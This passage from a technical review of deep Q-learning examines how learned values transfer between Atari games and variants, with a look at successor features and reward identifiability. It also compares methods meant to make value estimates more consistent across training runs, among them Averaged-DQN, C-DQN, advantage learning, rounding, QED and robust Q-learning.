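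Before the second round of training, they replaced the last layer with random weights. This layer turns the network's features into Q-values, so replacing it discarded the old values. The experiment therefore tests only whether the features are a good starting point.

They measured scores. For each pair of games, they compared the learning curve of the transferred network with that of a network trained from scratch:

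$$r = \frac{\text{area under transferred curve} - \text{area under curve from scratch}}{\text{area under curve from scratch}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the transferred agent collected 50% more over the whole of training, and a ratio of −0.5 means that it collected half as much. If we treat anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as no real difference, the 90 pairs for each method divide like this:

| Method | Transfer helped | Little difference | Transfer hurt |
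|---|---|---|---|
| DQV | 23 | 18 | 49 |
| Double DQN | 7 | 53 | 30 |

Some of the worst ratios are hard to interpret. A ratio below −1 means that the two areas have opposite signs. Eleven of the 12 ratios below −1 come from Pong, where an area can be negative because scores run from −21 to 21. If the agent trained from scratch had the negative area, the ratio would be negative even though transfer had helped. But leaving out Pong wouldn't change the overall result.

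Visual similarity didn't help much. Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist are both maze games, but with DQV the ratio was −0.09 for transfer from Bank Heist to Ms. Pac-Man and −0.99 in the other direction.

Transfer was also asymmetric. With DQV, a network trained on Boxing did well on Fishing Derby (0.55), while a network trained on Fishing Derby did badly on Boxing (−0.89). Fishing Derby gained from all nine other games, with ratios from 0.19 to 0.73, and Boxing from almost none, so the asymmetry may have little to do with how the two games are related. With Double DQN, however, no source game raised the ratio for Fishing Derby above 0.04, so the benefit depends on the learning method as well as the game.

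### Small changes to Catch

Sabatelli and Geurts expected better results from games that differ only slightly, so they made four versions of the falling-ball game Catch. The ordinary version has a paddle five pixels wide. One variant shrinks it to two pixels, another surrounds the ball and paddle with random pixel values, and a third mirrors the picture so that the ball seems to rise. The last two variants change only what the agent sees, so the true values stay the same. DQNs trained from scratch caught about 90% of the balls with the small paddle and nearly all in the other versions.

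The transfer ratio was negative for all 12 pairs of versions, ranging from −0.02 to −0.49. A network trained with the small paddle learned faster at first when it moved to the ordinary game, but it later got worse and only just reached the score of a network trained from scratch. A network that moved from the ordinary game to the mirrored one hardly improved.

They then transferred each network to the version it had already learned, again with a new random last layer. In one test they trained only the new layer, and in the other they trained the whole network. These are the area ratios:

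| What they trained | Ordinary | Small paddle | Random pixels | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Whole network | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.39 | −0.24 |

The agents played well almost immediately when their inner layers were frozen. The old features were therefore good enough, but training the whole network damaged them. Even the ratio of 0.39 is less encouraging than it looks, because those agents learned quickly but ended up catching only about 80% of the balls. The environment hadn't changed, so it can't explain these results.

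Sabatelli and Geurts suggest that the inner layers and the last layer have to learn together. When the last layer is random, its values are wrong almost everywhere, so the errors are large. The gradients also pass through this random layer to reach the inner layers, where they could easily spoil features that were fine before.

One test of this explanation used a network that combined the inner layers of a badly fine-tuned agent with a last layer that had worked well with the original features. The network's score rose, fell and then rose steadily. This is consistent with two parts having to adjust to each other, but the poor inner layers could also have caused the drop. A more direct test would keep the original last layer and continue training the whole network on the same game. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the damage came from discarding the old values.

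Transfer did help in a fifth version of Catch, where the agent earned a reward only after catching five balls in a row. A DQN trained from scratch never improved, probably because it almost never found a reward, but a network already trained on ordinary Catch did learn. Reusing a network can therefore be worthwhile even when it is a poor starting point, if training from scratch fails.

### Keeping some of the layers

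Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, also discarded the last layer. They trained Rainbow on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid, then copied the first two or four of the network's five layers into a new network. They either froze the copied layers or let them keep learning. The experiment had 111 runs in total, with three per combination, including transfers from a game to itself.

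The results depended mostly on the new game. Copied layers made little difference on Berzerk, helped on Krull and hurt on River Raid. Two frozen layers from Berzerk also helped on Krull, which looks similar, but two from River Raid did not.

Surprisingly, a new network never learned a useful policy for River Raid when its first four layers were copied from a network trained on the same game and frozen. A good last layer for those features exists, because the original network had one, but training failed to find it again. On Catch, by contrast, training only the last layer worked almost at once.

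The two studies also differ on whether freezing the copied layers helps. Tyo and Lipton generally got better scores when the layers could keep learning, whereas Sabatelli and Geurts got better scores on Catch when the layers were frozen. Tyo and Lipton tested three games with three runs per combination, which is too few to settle the question. Their results show, however, that good features don't guarantee that Q-learning will find good values a second time.

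### Official variants of the same game

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) had more success with variants of a single game. Many Atari cartridges came with several versions of a game, which players chose with switches on the console. Rusu and colleagues used all 72 official versions of three games: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. Because they used every version, they couldn't pick changes that happened to favour or harm the agents.

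Some versions change the dynamics. In Space Invaders, the enemies' bombs can fall faster or zigzag, and in one version of Breakout, the ball breaks through the bricks instead of bouncing off them. Other versions mainly change the picture, for example by making the aliens invisible.

The researchers trained agents on each version for 200 million steps with Rainbow-IQN, a form of Rainbow that learns the distribution of returns and not just their average. They then tested the agents from the basic version of each game on all its variants, first without further training and then after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. They reported scores as a percentage of those achieved by agents trained only on that variant.

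The frozen agents usually scored below the specialists, but often well above zero. They beat the specialists on some versions of "Timed Breakout", where the ball moves by the same rules but the screen shows the time instead of the score. The specialists had trained for just as long on the version being tested, so they had evidently not learned to play it very well. A score of 100% on this scale may therefore still be poor play.

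Rusu and colleagues found statistically significant interactions between changes in all three games, meaning that theaggregate effect of several changes was not simply the sum of their separate effects. For example, if faster bombs and moving shields each lowered an agent's score by 20%, both together might lower it by 40% or reduce it almost to zero. Testing an agent on one change at a time can therefore give a poor idea of how it will perform under several.

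In most cases, the fine-tuned agents beat both the frozen agents and new agents trained from scratch for the same 10 million steps. The benefit varied a lot. On Freeway, for instance, agents trained from scratch also learned a good deal in that time.

Another variant was often a better starting point than the basic version. Rusu and colleagues tested every specialist, frozen, on every other version of its game. When they picked the three best specialists for each variant and used one of them at random in each episode, the median score was over 40% of the score of the variant's own specialist in all three games. This beat the agents from the basic version. However, someone facing a new variant would first have to test all the old agents on it to find the best three.

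These results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each version, Rusu and colleagues searched over a grid of training settings and reported the three best agents. The results therefore don't show how well a typical training run would transfer, or how much transfer would vary between seeds with the same settings.

### Why the results differ

Transfer between the versions of Catch failed every time, even though they are at least as similar to each other as the variants of Space Invaders are. Similarity between the old and new environments therefore can't fully explain whether transfer works.

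One likely reason is how the last layer was initialized. Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole value function, including the last layer, starting from the old agent's weights. That makes sense for variants of one game, where the buttons keep their meaning and many of the old values are still roughly right. Sabatelli and Geurts started with a random last layer, even in the Catch experiments, where the actions hadn't changed. If Sabatelli and Geurts's explanation is correct, this alone could have ruined the inner layers.

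Whether fine-tuning beats training from scratch also depends on the length of training. For example, a fine-tuned agent might score 40 after a short time and level off at 60, while an agent trained from scratch might score 10 at first and eventually reach 90. Rusu and colleagues stopped after 10 million steps, a twentieth of a full run. At that point the fine-tuned agent in this example would still be ahead, but over a long run the area ratio would favour the agent trained from scratch. Fine-tuning can therefore be the right choice when training time is short, even if training from scratch would eventually produce a better agent.

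The training method may also matter. Rusu and colleagues cite earlier experiments on selected variants of four Atari games as evidence that DQNs can transfer well if their training includes regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Sabatelli and Geurts cite the same experiments as a sign that DQNs transfer poorly. Both could be right if ordinary DQNs become too specialised and regularised ones less so.

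No experiment has separated these factors. To separate them, an experiment would have to fine-tune the same networks on the same variants, once with the old last layer and once with a random one, and follow both for a full run. All three studies measured only scores, so a new experiment would also need to record the Q-values to show whether fine-tuning corrects them or only restores the order of the actions.

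### When only the rewards change

If the dynamics stay the same and only the rewards change, an agent can reuse part of its old values exactly. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by splitting each value into two parts. They describe every move by a list of features $\phi$, such as whether the agent picked up a certain kind of object, and write the reward as a weighted sum of these features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The *successor features* $\psi_\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The value is then

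$$q_\pi(s,a) = \psi_\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

In the column game, we can use leaving at the top and leaving at the bottom as the two features. Only the bottom exit earns a reward, so the weights are (0, 1). For an agent that always goes down, the successor features of moving down from square 1 are (0, 0.81), which gives the same value as before, 0.81. If the designer doubles the reward at the bottom, the weights become (0, 2) and the agent can compute the new value, 1.62, without further training.

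An agent can also store the successor features of several old policies. When the rewards change, it computes each action's new value under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. They prove that, if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state.

Suppose the agent has stored the policies "always go up" and "always go down", and both exits now give a reward of 1. The highest value from square 1 is 1, for leaving at the top, and the highest value from square 3 is also 1, for leaving at the bottom. The new policy therefore takes the nearest exit, while each old policy earns only 0.81 from the square farther from its exit.

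With inexact values the guarantee is weaker. If every stored value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the new policy can fall short of the best stored policy by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A second theorem bounds how much worse the new policy can be than the optimal one. The bound grows with the distance between the new reward weights and the closest weights for which the agent has learned an optimal policy.

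Barreto and colleagues combined the method with DQN to control a simulated two-joint arm. The agent trained on four target positions, and its scores also improved on eight others for which it had learned no separate policy. The test was favourable because the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent already had the right description of each new task.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) point out in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that successor features are specific to a policy. Suppose the agent in the column game has stored only the features for "always go down", and the reward moves to the top exit. In square 2, both moves have a value of 0, because an agent that goes up once and then heads down never reaches the top exit. The stored features are exactly right for that policy, but the values computed from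 them don't favor going up.

Lehnert and colleagues tested this with a single set of successor features that kept learning as the goal moved between the corners of a ten-by-ten grid. When the agent explored heavily each time the goal moved, it needed 34 steps per episode on average, compared with 99 for an agent that learned ordinary Q-values. When it took a random action 30% of the time throughout, it learned to reach the first goal but not the later ones. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than its old policies. If those policies are all bad for the new task, the agent can still do badly.

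### Why changed dynamics break the guarantee

Successor features are totals over the states the agent reached under the old dynamics, so they can become wrong when the dynamics change. In the slippery column game, the successor features of moving down from square 1 change from (0, 0.81) to about (0.11, 0.69), because the agent now sometimes slips out at the top. Suppose the designer also adds a penalty of 5 for leaving at the top. The stored features still give moving down a value of 0.81, but its true value is about $0.69 - 5 \times 0.11$, or roughly 0.15.

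We can still apply the theorem by counting the change in the values as part of the error $\varepsilon$. With the original rewards, the largest error in the slippery game is 0.12. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem then allows a loss of up to $2 \times 0.12 / 0.1 = 2.4$, although no return in this game can exceed 1. The old values actually lead to perfect play here, but the theorem can't guarantee it. (The limits on how far true values can move have the same weakness at high discount factors.)

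Barreto and colleagues note that if the dynamics changed, the agent could keep the reward weights and relearn only the successor features. However, the successor features are usually the harder part to learn. They obey their own Bellman equation, with a feature in place of the reward, so learning them involves the same bootstrapping as learning Q-values, while estimating the reward weights is ordinary supervised learning.

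### Values as a judge

Unlike a playing agent, a judge may have to compare values across different states or against a fixed threshold, and errors in their overall level then matter.

Some uses fall in between, such as limiting an agent's side effects. A designer might penalise each action by how much it changes the learned value of some other goal, compared with doing nothing. An error that shifts both values equally cancels out, but any error in the difference between them enters the penalty. In the traffic task from earlier, with two cars waiting in one lane and none in the other, the learned values of the two actions differed by 525, while the optimal values differed by 47. The network chose the right action, but a penalty based on its values would be about 11 times too large. A change in the environment's dynamics could distort the penalty further, even if the agent's choices stayed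 the same.

Networks trained in different environments may share weaknesses, which would make one less useful as a check on the other. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for a tiny change to the screen that would alter a Double DQN's choice of action in one state of an Atari game, then added the same change to every screen of a different game, played by a network trained on that game.

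Korkmaz measured the loss in score on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means doing as badly as an agent that always takes the worst action. Changes found in other games with one search method caused losses between 0.31 and 0.99, while random noise of the same strength caused a loss of at most 0.08 in any of the six games. With another search method, the loss was above 0.9 in Road Runner and Pong and about 0.3 in James Bond, but no larger than with random noise in the remaining three games.

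Networks trained on different games can therefore share weaknesses, though how often they do seems to depend on the search method. Korkmaz measured scores and actions, so we don't know whether the networks' Q-values were wrong in similar ways. The altered screens also wouldn't affect a judge that never sees them. Still, it would be unwise to treat two networks as independent checks just because they learned in different environments.

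### Recovering the objective from the values

A designer who expects the dynamics to change could try to extract the rewards from the old values and train a new agent on those rewards. This could be useful because the goal can stay the same when the dynamics change. The Bellman equation seems to make the extraction possible, since the expected reward for a move is its value minus the expected discounted value of the next state.

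Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even exact Q-values reveal only this average. If the reward depends on where a move leads, many different rewards fit the same Q-values. Take a move that leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1, and suppose the Q-values show that its expected reward is 1. Here are three rewards that fit, and what each would imply if the probabilities changed to 0.8 and 0.2:

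| Reward in A | Reward in B | Expected reward, old dynamics | Expected reward, new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −98 | 892 | 1 | 100 |
| 102 | −908 | 1 | −100 |

We can get any number $L$ in the last column by choosing a reward of $2 - L$ in A and $9L - 8$ in B. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every state and action whose dynamics differ between the two environments, we can choose a reward function that fits the old Q-values perfectly and gives any expected reward we like in the new environment. Rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour have the same problem, because policies can be computed from Q-values and so contain no more information about the rewards.

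The theorem applies however small the change is, but a smaller change requires more extreme rewards. If only 0.1% of the probability moves from A to B, changing the expected reward by 1 requires a difference of 1,000 between the rewards in A and B. If the designer knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected reward can change by at most 0.002. The ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the move leads, because averaging over the possible next states then leaves the reward unchanged. The theorem therefore matters most when the designer knows little about the possible rewards.

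A Q-value can be wrong in a new environment even if we know the reward exactly, because it already includes the effects of the old dynamics. Using old Q-values directly as an objective would carry those effects into the new environment. An inferred reward can also be wrong there, but because the old data fit too many possible rewards.

Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity about rewards, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note in their review of earlier work. In the example, suppose exact Q-values from the environment with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 also gave an expected reward of 1. The two equations for the two unknown rewards would then have only one solution, a reward of 1 in both states. A DQN's inaccurate values would make the answer much less certain. If the second expected reward were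 too high by 0.1, the solution would be 0.9 for A and 1.9 for B.

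## What makes learned values more consistent, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to make deep Q-learning more consistent by changing the training targets, the gaps between action values, the side effects of updates, how the agent uses values to choose actions, and the training environment. They have usually judged the results by scores, but a method can raise scores while leaving the values wrong. It can also make separate runs agree on the same mistake.

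### Averaging the targets

DQN computes its targets with a single older copy of the network, so any error in that copy directly affects the targets. *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) instead averages the values from the last $K$ copies. The finished agent uses the same kind of average to choose its actions.

To show why this should help, they consider a chain of states without rewards, in which the agent always moves on to the next state. Each time the algorithm fits a network to its targets, the fit misses in every state by a random error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The value of the first state then contains its own error, the discounted error of the second state from the round before, and so on down the chain. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

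$$\text{Var}[Q(s_0)] = \sigma^2\,(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots)$$

For a long chain and a discount factor of 0.99, the sum is about 50. Errors with a standard deviation of 1 in each state therefore give the first state's value a standard deviation of about 7.

Averaging $K$ copies divides the first term by $K$ and the later terms by more than $K$, because errors from further down the chain are averaged several times. With two copies, the first state's errors have weights of 1/2 and 1/2, which halves their variance. The second state's errors have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which reduces their variance to 3/8 of its original value. With ten copies, the standard deviation of the first state's value falls from about 7 to 2.2 or less.

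The extra computation is moderate because the algorithm runs $K$ networks instead of one to compute each target but still trains only one. Training $K$ separate networks and averaging them would take $K$ times as much computation and, in this model, reduce the variance by less.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, though. Each copy starts from the weights of the one before, and only 1% of the replay memory changes between copies, so if one copy's value for a state is too high, the next copy's probably is too. If the errors of ten copies had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging the copies would only reduce the error variance to 55% of a single copy's, compared with 10% if the errors were independent.

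On Atari, the method nevertheless worked well. These are the mean scores of seven runs after 120 million frames, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

| Game | DQN | 5 copies | 10 copies | 15 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | – |
| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) |
| Asterix | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,365 (619) |

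Anschel and colleagues conclude that runs vary less as the number of copies grows. On Seaquest, however, the spread was smallest with five copies. With 15 copies, it was almost twice as large as with DQN, but smaller relative to the mean score (28% compared with 42%).

Some of the variation in DQN's scores on Breakout came from sudden drops that usually disappeared by the next test. Averaging may therefore make the runs' final scores more alike partly by smoothing out these drops, without making their policies more similar.

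The learned values also became more accurate, at least on a 20-by-20 grid where the researchers could calculate the optimal values. DQN overestimated these values, and averaging more copies eventually reduced the overestimation. The average value estimates also fell on the Atari games, but the researchers did not compare them with the returns the agents obtained.

### A loss that cannot rise

Averaging makes values less likely to diverge, but they still can. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) presents C-DQN, a version of DQN whose training loss cannot rise on a fixed dataset.

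For every transition, C-DQN computes two squared errors. One is DQN's usual error, with a target from the frozen target network. The other takes the target from the network in training, as in the residual minimization that Fujimoto and colleagues tested. C-DQN trains on whichever is larger:

$$L(\theta;\theta^-) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{(y_{\theta^-} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2,\; (y_{\theta} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big\}\Big]$$

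Here $y_\theta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta)$, and $y_{\theta^-}$ is the same with the older weights.

In DQN, the loss can jump when the algorithm copies the new weights to the target network, because all the targets change. C-DQN's loss averages the larger of two errors for each transition. Copying the weights makes the two errors equal, so the loss becomes the average of the second error alone. The loss was at least that large just before the copy, so the copy can't raise it, and training lowers it between copies.

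But a loss that never rises doesn't guarantee correct values. In the earlier example, the two states have estimated values $w$ and $2w$, and DQN with equal sampling multiplies $w$ by 1.188 at every copy. If C-DQN starts with $w = 1$ in both networks, the two squared errors in state 1 are $(1.98 - w)^2$ and $(0.98w)^2$. Lowering $w$ increases the first and raising $w$ increases the second, while the errors in state 2 are too small to matter. C-DQN therefore stays at $w = 1$ forever, although the true values are 0.

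C-DQN scored about as well as DQN on Pong and Space Invaders. An agent that trained only on the second error hardly learned, even though its loss was much smaller. One reason is that this error can shrink when the value of the next state falls. Suppose an agent discovers an unexpected reward of 1. Q-learning raises the value of the rewarded action by 1. Minimizing the second error raises it by only about 0.5 and lowers the value of the best next action by about 0.5, which may make a worse action look better in the next state.

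C-DQN's advantage over DQN appeared when the data had gaps. When the researchers randomly discarded half of the transitions on Space Invaders, DQN diverged, while C-DQN learned only slightly more slowly than with all the data. DQN also diverged when new transitions replaced randomly chosen ones in the replay memory instead of the oldest ones.

The paper also compares runs with different random seeds on a simulated physics task, cooling a quantum oscillator. The C-DQN runs had similar learning curves and final results, while the DQN runs fluctuated and some never came close to the best. This is evidence that scores became more consistent, but the experiment did not compare the runs' learned values or actions.

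The price is a bias when transitions are random. For a given state and action, the second error averages to

$$\big(\text{Bellman error}\big)^2 + \gamma^2\,\text{Var}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The second term is smallest when all possible next states have the same value, so it pulls their values together even if one state is actually much better than another.

In one test, a simulated canoe earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over, and turbulence often moves it further than paddling does. C-DQN scored slightly worse than DQN on this test, and its Q-values lay between those of DQN and the method that uses only the second error. C-DQN also seemed to do worse than DQN on some Atari games with a lot of randomness or hidden information, such as Fishing Derby and Time Pilot.

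### Wider action gaps

The next method deliberately makes some values wrong. *Advantage learning* subtracts part of the gap between the best action and the trained action from the usual target:

$$y_{\text{AL}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \beta\,\big[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big], \qquad 0 \le \beta < 1$$

The bracket is zero for the best action, so that action's target stays the same, while the target for every other action is lower. When the values are stored in a table, training therefore ends with the correct value for the best action, and the gap between that value and each other action's value grows by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$.

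In square 2 of the column game, the optimal values are 0.90 for down and 0.73 for up. With $\beta = 0.9$, the gap between them becomes ten times as wide and the value of up falls to −0.81. No policy can get a return below 0 in this game, so −0.81 is not the true value of up under any policy. But errors in the network now have to be ten times larger to reverse the decision.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, argue that ordinary optimal values understate the loss from mistakes. An optimal value assumes that the agent makes a mistake once and then acts perfectly, but an agent with a wrong estimate may repeat the mistake every time. In their example, an agent can eat cake for an immediate reward, but half the time this traps it permanently in a bad state. Suppose the action gap, which is the difference between the optimal values of abstaining and eating,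 is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that eats cake at every opportunity then loses about 0.2, twice the action gap.

A family of modified targets, including advantage learning, provably keeps the best action best and never narrows the gaps between its value and the values of other actions. The proof assumes that the algorithm can represent every value exactly, so it doesn't cover deep networks.

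In tests on 60 Atari games with ten runs each, advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 games and significantly worse on one after 100 million frames. The median improvement across games was 8.4%. Advantage learning changes a single line of DQN's learning rule, so it adds negligible computation.

In one episode of Space Invaders, Bellemare and colleagues also found much wider gaps between action values than DQN's. The highest value in each state was lower, which they consider more realistic. Wider gaps could reduce overestimation because the maximum is most biased when several actions have similar estimates. A single episode is weak evidence, and they did not compare the values with measured returns.

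The method can thus make the value of the best action more accurate and the values of the other actions less accurate. This is fine for an agent that only needs to choose an action, but it is bad for the side-effect penalty discussed in the last section, which depends on differences between action values. With $\beta = 0.9$, the penalty could be ten times too large even if training worked perfectly.

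*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) makes a similar trade in automated planning. A network learns from a teacher's solutions, and the best action is the one with the lowest value. An extra term in the loss separates the teacher's actions from the others. This biases the values, partly because an action the teacher didn't choose may be just as good, but the resulting policy can still be optimal.

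### Penalizing changes in other states

Advantage learning makes decisions harder to reverse but doesn't stop an update from shifting values in unrelated states. Tang and Berseth's penalty directly discourages those shifts. In the column game, it would discourage the update in square 2 that happened to change the greedy action in square 1.

The penalty reduced churn within each run and raised scores, but this doesn't show that separate runs end up with more similar values. The penalty also discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. For example, if the value of moving down from square 1 is too low, the penalty discourages an update in square 2 that would happen to raise it. Too strong a penalty should therefore slow learning.

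How well such a method works may depend on the algorithm. For example, normalization narrowed the spread between seeds for PPO but not for SAC.

### Rounding the values

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* uses rounding to make separate runs choose the same actions, which none of the methods so far directly aims to do. If two runs produce almost the same number, rounding both numbers to a coarse grid will usually make them identical.

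In the theory, all runs round their values to the same grid, which has a random offset. If two values differ by $\Delta$, and $\Delta$ is smaller than the grid spacing $w$, they round to different grid points with probability $\Delta/w$. For example, two values 0.02 apart on a grid with a spacing of 0.2 have a 10% chance of rounding differently. A coarser grid makes agreement more likely but allows larger rounding errors, up to half the spacing for each value.

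The paper proves that this can make entire runs identical with high probability when values are a linear function of fixed features. For an agent that has to explore, the guarantee requires an extremely large number of episodes, because the bound grows with the 56th power of the number of features. In practice, much less data can be enough. On CartPole, with a fixed dataset and a grid spacing of 0.2, runs that each used only part of the data still learned identical weights.

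For deep networks, the researchers rounded the Q-values instead of the weights. They used PQN, a recent deep Q-learning method, on Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, with 15 runs for each version. They then compared the runs' actions in the same recorded states. Rounding increased agreement in both games, but on Breakout the rounded agents had low returns, so they often agreed on bad actions.

Small action gaps can explain how this happens. Suppose one network gives 5.03 for left and 5.08 for right, and another gives 5.07 for left and 5.02 for right. On a grid that includes 5.1 and has a spacing of 0.2, all four values round to 5.1. If the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, both agents go left, but they agree only because left is listed first.

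With both rounding and regularization, the agents kept most of the gain in agreement, and their returns were about as high as those of ordinary PQN. Regularization alone didn't produce high agreement. The experiments measured scores and actions, so they don't show that the values became more accurate, and the rounding itself adds error.

### Raising the temperature where values disagree

A small difference in values can reverse a greedy decision completely. A policy that chooses at random, with higher probabilities for better actions, reacts more gradually. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann policy*:

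$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how random the policy is. At a very low temperature, the policy is almost greedy, and at a very high one, it chooses all actions about equally often.

Hussing and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such policies in a given state is at most $2D/\tau$, where $D$ is the largest difference between the two networks' values for any action in that state.

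The proof starts from the definition of the divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi_1 - \log \pi_2$ over the actions of the first policy. The logarithm of a Boltzmann probability is $Q/\tau - \log Z$, so for any action the difference is

$$\frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{\tau} + \big(\log Z_2 - \log Z_1\big).$$

The first term is at most $D/\tau$. The second term, $\log Z_2 - \log Z_1$, has the same bound. $Q_2$ exceeds $Q_1$ by at most $D$ for every action, so each term in the sum $Z_2$ is at most $e^{D/\tau}$ times the matching term in $Z_1$, which means $Z_2$ is at most $e^{D/\tau} Z_1$. The total is therefore at most $2D/\tau$.

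With a disagreement of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the divergence is at most 1, but it can be much smaller. If one network gives two actions values of 5.0 and 4.5, and the other gives them 4.5 and 5.0, the divergence is 0.12. At a temperature of 0.01, the same two networks have a divergence of about 50, because each policy almost always takes the action that the other almost never takes.

Networks can have very different values and still have the same policy. The values of networks A and B, introduced at the beginning, differ by a constant 10, which cancels out in their Boltzmann policies. The policies are therefore identical, although the bound allows a divergence of up to 20 at a temperature of 1.

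Raising the temperature far enough would make any two runs match, but the agents would then act at random. Hussing and colleagues therefore raise it only where the values are likely to differ between runs. Their method, QED, trains two critics within each run and uses the difference between them as a stand-in for the difference between runs. In each state, it samples eight actions from the current policy, measures how much the critics' values for them differ, and sets a higher temperature the more they differ, so the temperature falls as the critics converge.

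High temperatures can also do harm by leading the policy to try actions outside the training data. In one example, a task had one state and two reward peaks, at actions −2 and 2, but the training data covered only actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy stayed near the peak at −2. At 0.15, it also tried actions outside the data, where the critic's values were much too high, and it drifted away from both peaks. QED was therefore tested only with two versions of SAC that already had some protection against such errors.

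On 18 continuous-control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between runs about 100-fold. With a well-chosen setting, returns stayed about the same. With the strictest setting, returns fell by about 5% for the more robust of the two methods and by over 10% for the other. The more robust method also had up to 50% less uncertainty in its measured returns, but the other did not improve in this way.

QED also lengthens training, since an agent with a high temperature keeps exploring until its critics agree, which can take a long time. At the lowest divergence measured, a fixed high temperature gave a mean return about 7% lower than QED's. On a hopping task where ordinary runs varied widely, a strict setting made all the runs end with almost the same return, which was higher than before.

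These results are good evidence that a method can make behaviour more consistent with little loss in score. They don't show that the values became more accurate. The theorem covers only a finite list of actions and Boltzmann policies, but the experiments used continuous actions and bell-curve policies. On harder tasks, the divergence often stayed above 1.

### Preparing for changed dynamics

All of these methods are meant to make runs in one environment more consistent. To prepare a network for other environments, designers can train it on a range of dynamics or plan for the worst case within that range.

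The two approaches can lead to different behaviour. Take the agent from earlier that earns 1 per step until it fails, and give it a safe mode that earns 0.6 per step and never fails. The designer only knows that the chance of failure while working is somewhere between 0 and 1% per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true values are:

| Policy | No failures | 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
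| Always work | 100 | 50.3 |
| Always use safe mode | 60 | 60 |

If a DQN trains on equal amounts of data from both versions and can't tell them apart, it learns values as if every working step had a 0.5% chance of failure. It therefore gives working a value of about 67 and prefers it to safe mode. This is a reasonable compromise, but the value is wrong for both versions.

*Robust Q-learning* assumes the worst instead. For each state and action, the designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible dynamics, and the robust Bellman equation takes the least favourable:

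$$Q(s,a) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

In the example, the worst case for working is a 1% chance of failure, so the robust agent uses safe mode and values it at 60. If failures happen 1% of the time, the robust agent earns about 10 more than an agent that chooses to work. If they never happen, as in the ordinary environment, it earns 60 instead of 100, or 40% less.

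In exchange, an exact robust value is a lower bound on the robust policy's true value, as long as the real dynamics are in the set. An average over several environments doesn't guarantee such a bound. The robust value would therefore suit the designer from the last section who requires a minimum expected return before starting a game.

The equation can be too pessimistic because it uses the worst dynamics separately for each state and action. In cart-pole, the pole might be treated as long in one state and short in the next, though a real pole has one length. With a larger set of possible dynamics, the agent may lose more return by guarding against combinations that can't occur.

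Robust targets are also harder to compute from experience, because the replay memory only shows what happened under the actual dynamics. In one simple case, the designer assumes that up to a share $\delta$ of the probability could go to any state at all. The worst case sends it to the state with the lowest value, so the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[(1-\delta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \delta \min_{\bar s}\max_{a'} Q(\bar s,a')\Big].$$

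But when a neural network estimates the values, the lowest value over many states is likely to be an underestimate. This is the opposite of the overestimation caused by taking the maximum, and it would make the agent more cautious than the designer intended.

### Comparing values with returns before reuse

Anyone planning to rely on a network's values in a new environment should test them there first, however the network was trained. The most direct test is to start the agent in a sample of states from that environment, run its greedy policy, and compare the discounted returns with the learned values. The returns must use the same discount factor and treatment of rewards as training, so raw Atari scores can't be used.

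Checking the value level takes far fewer episodes than checking the action gaps. Suppose returns from a state have a standard deviation of 20. The average return over 100 episodes then has a standard error of 2, which is enough to detect that a value is 10 too high. If two actions differ by 1, a tester would want a standard error of about 0.5 for the difference to tell which is better, and that takes about 3,200 episodes for each action in each state. Using the same random numbers for both actions could reduce the number of episodes needed.

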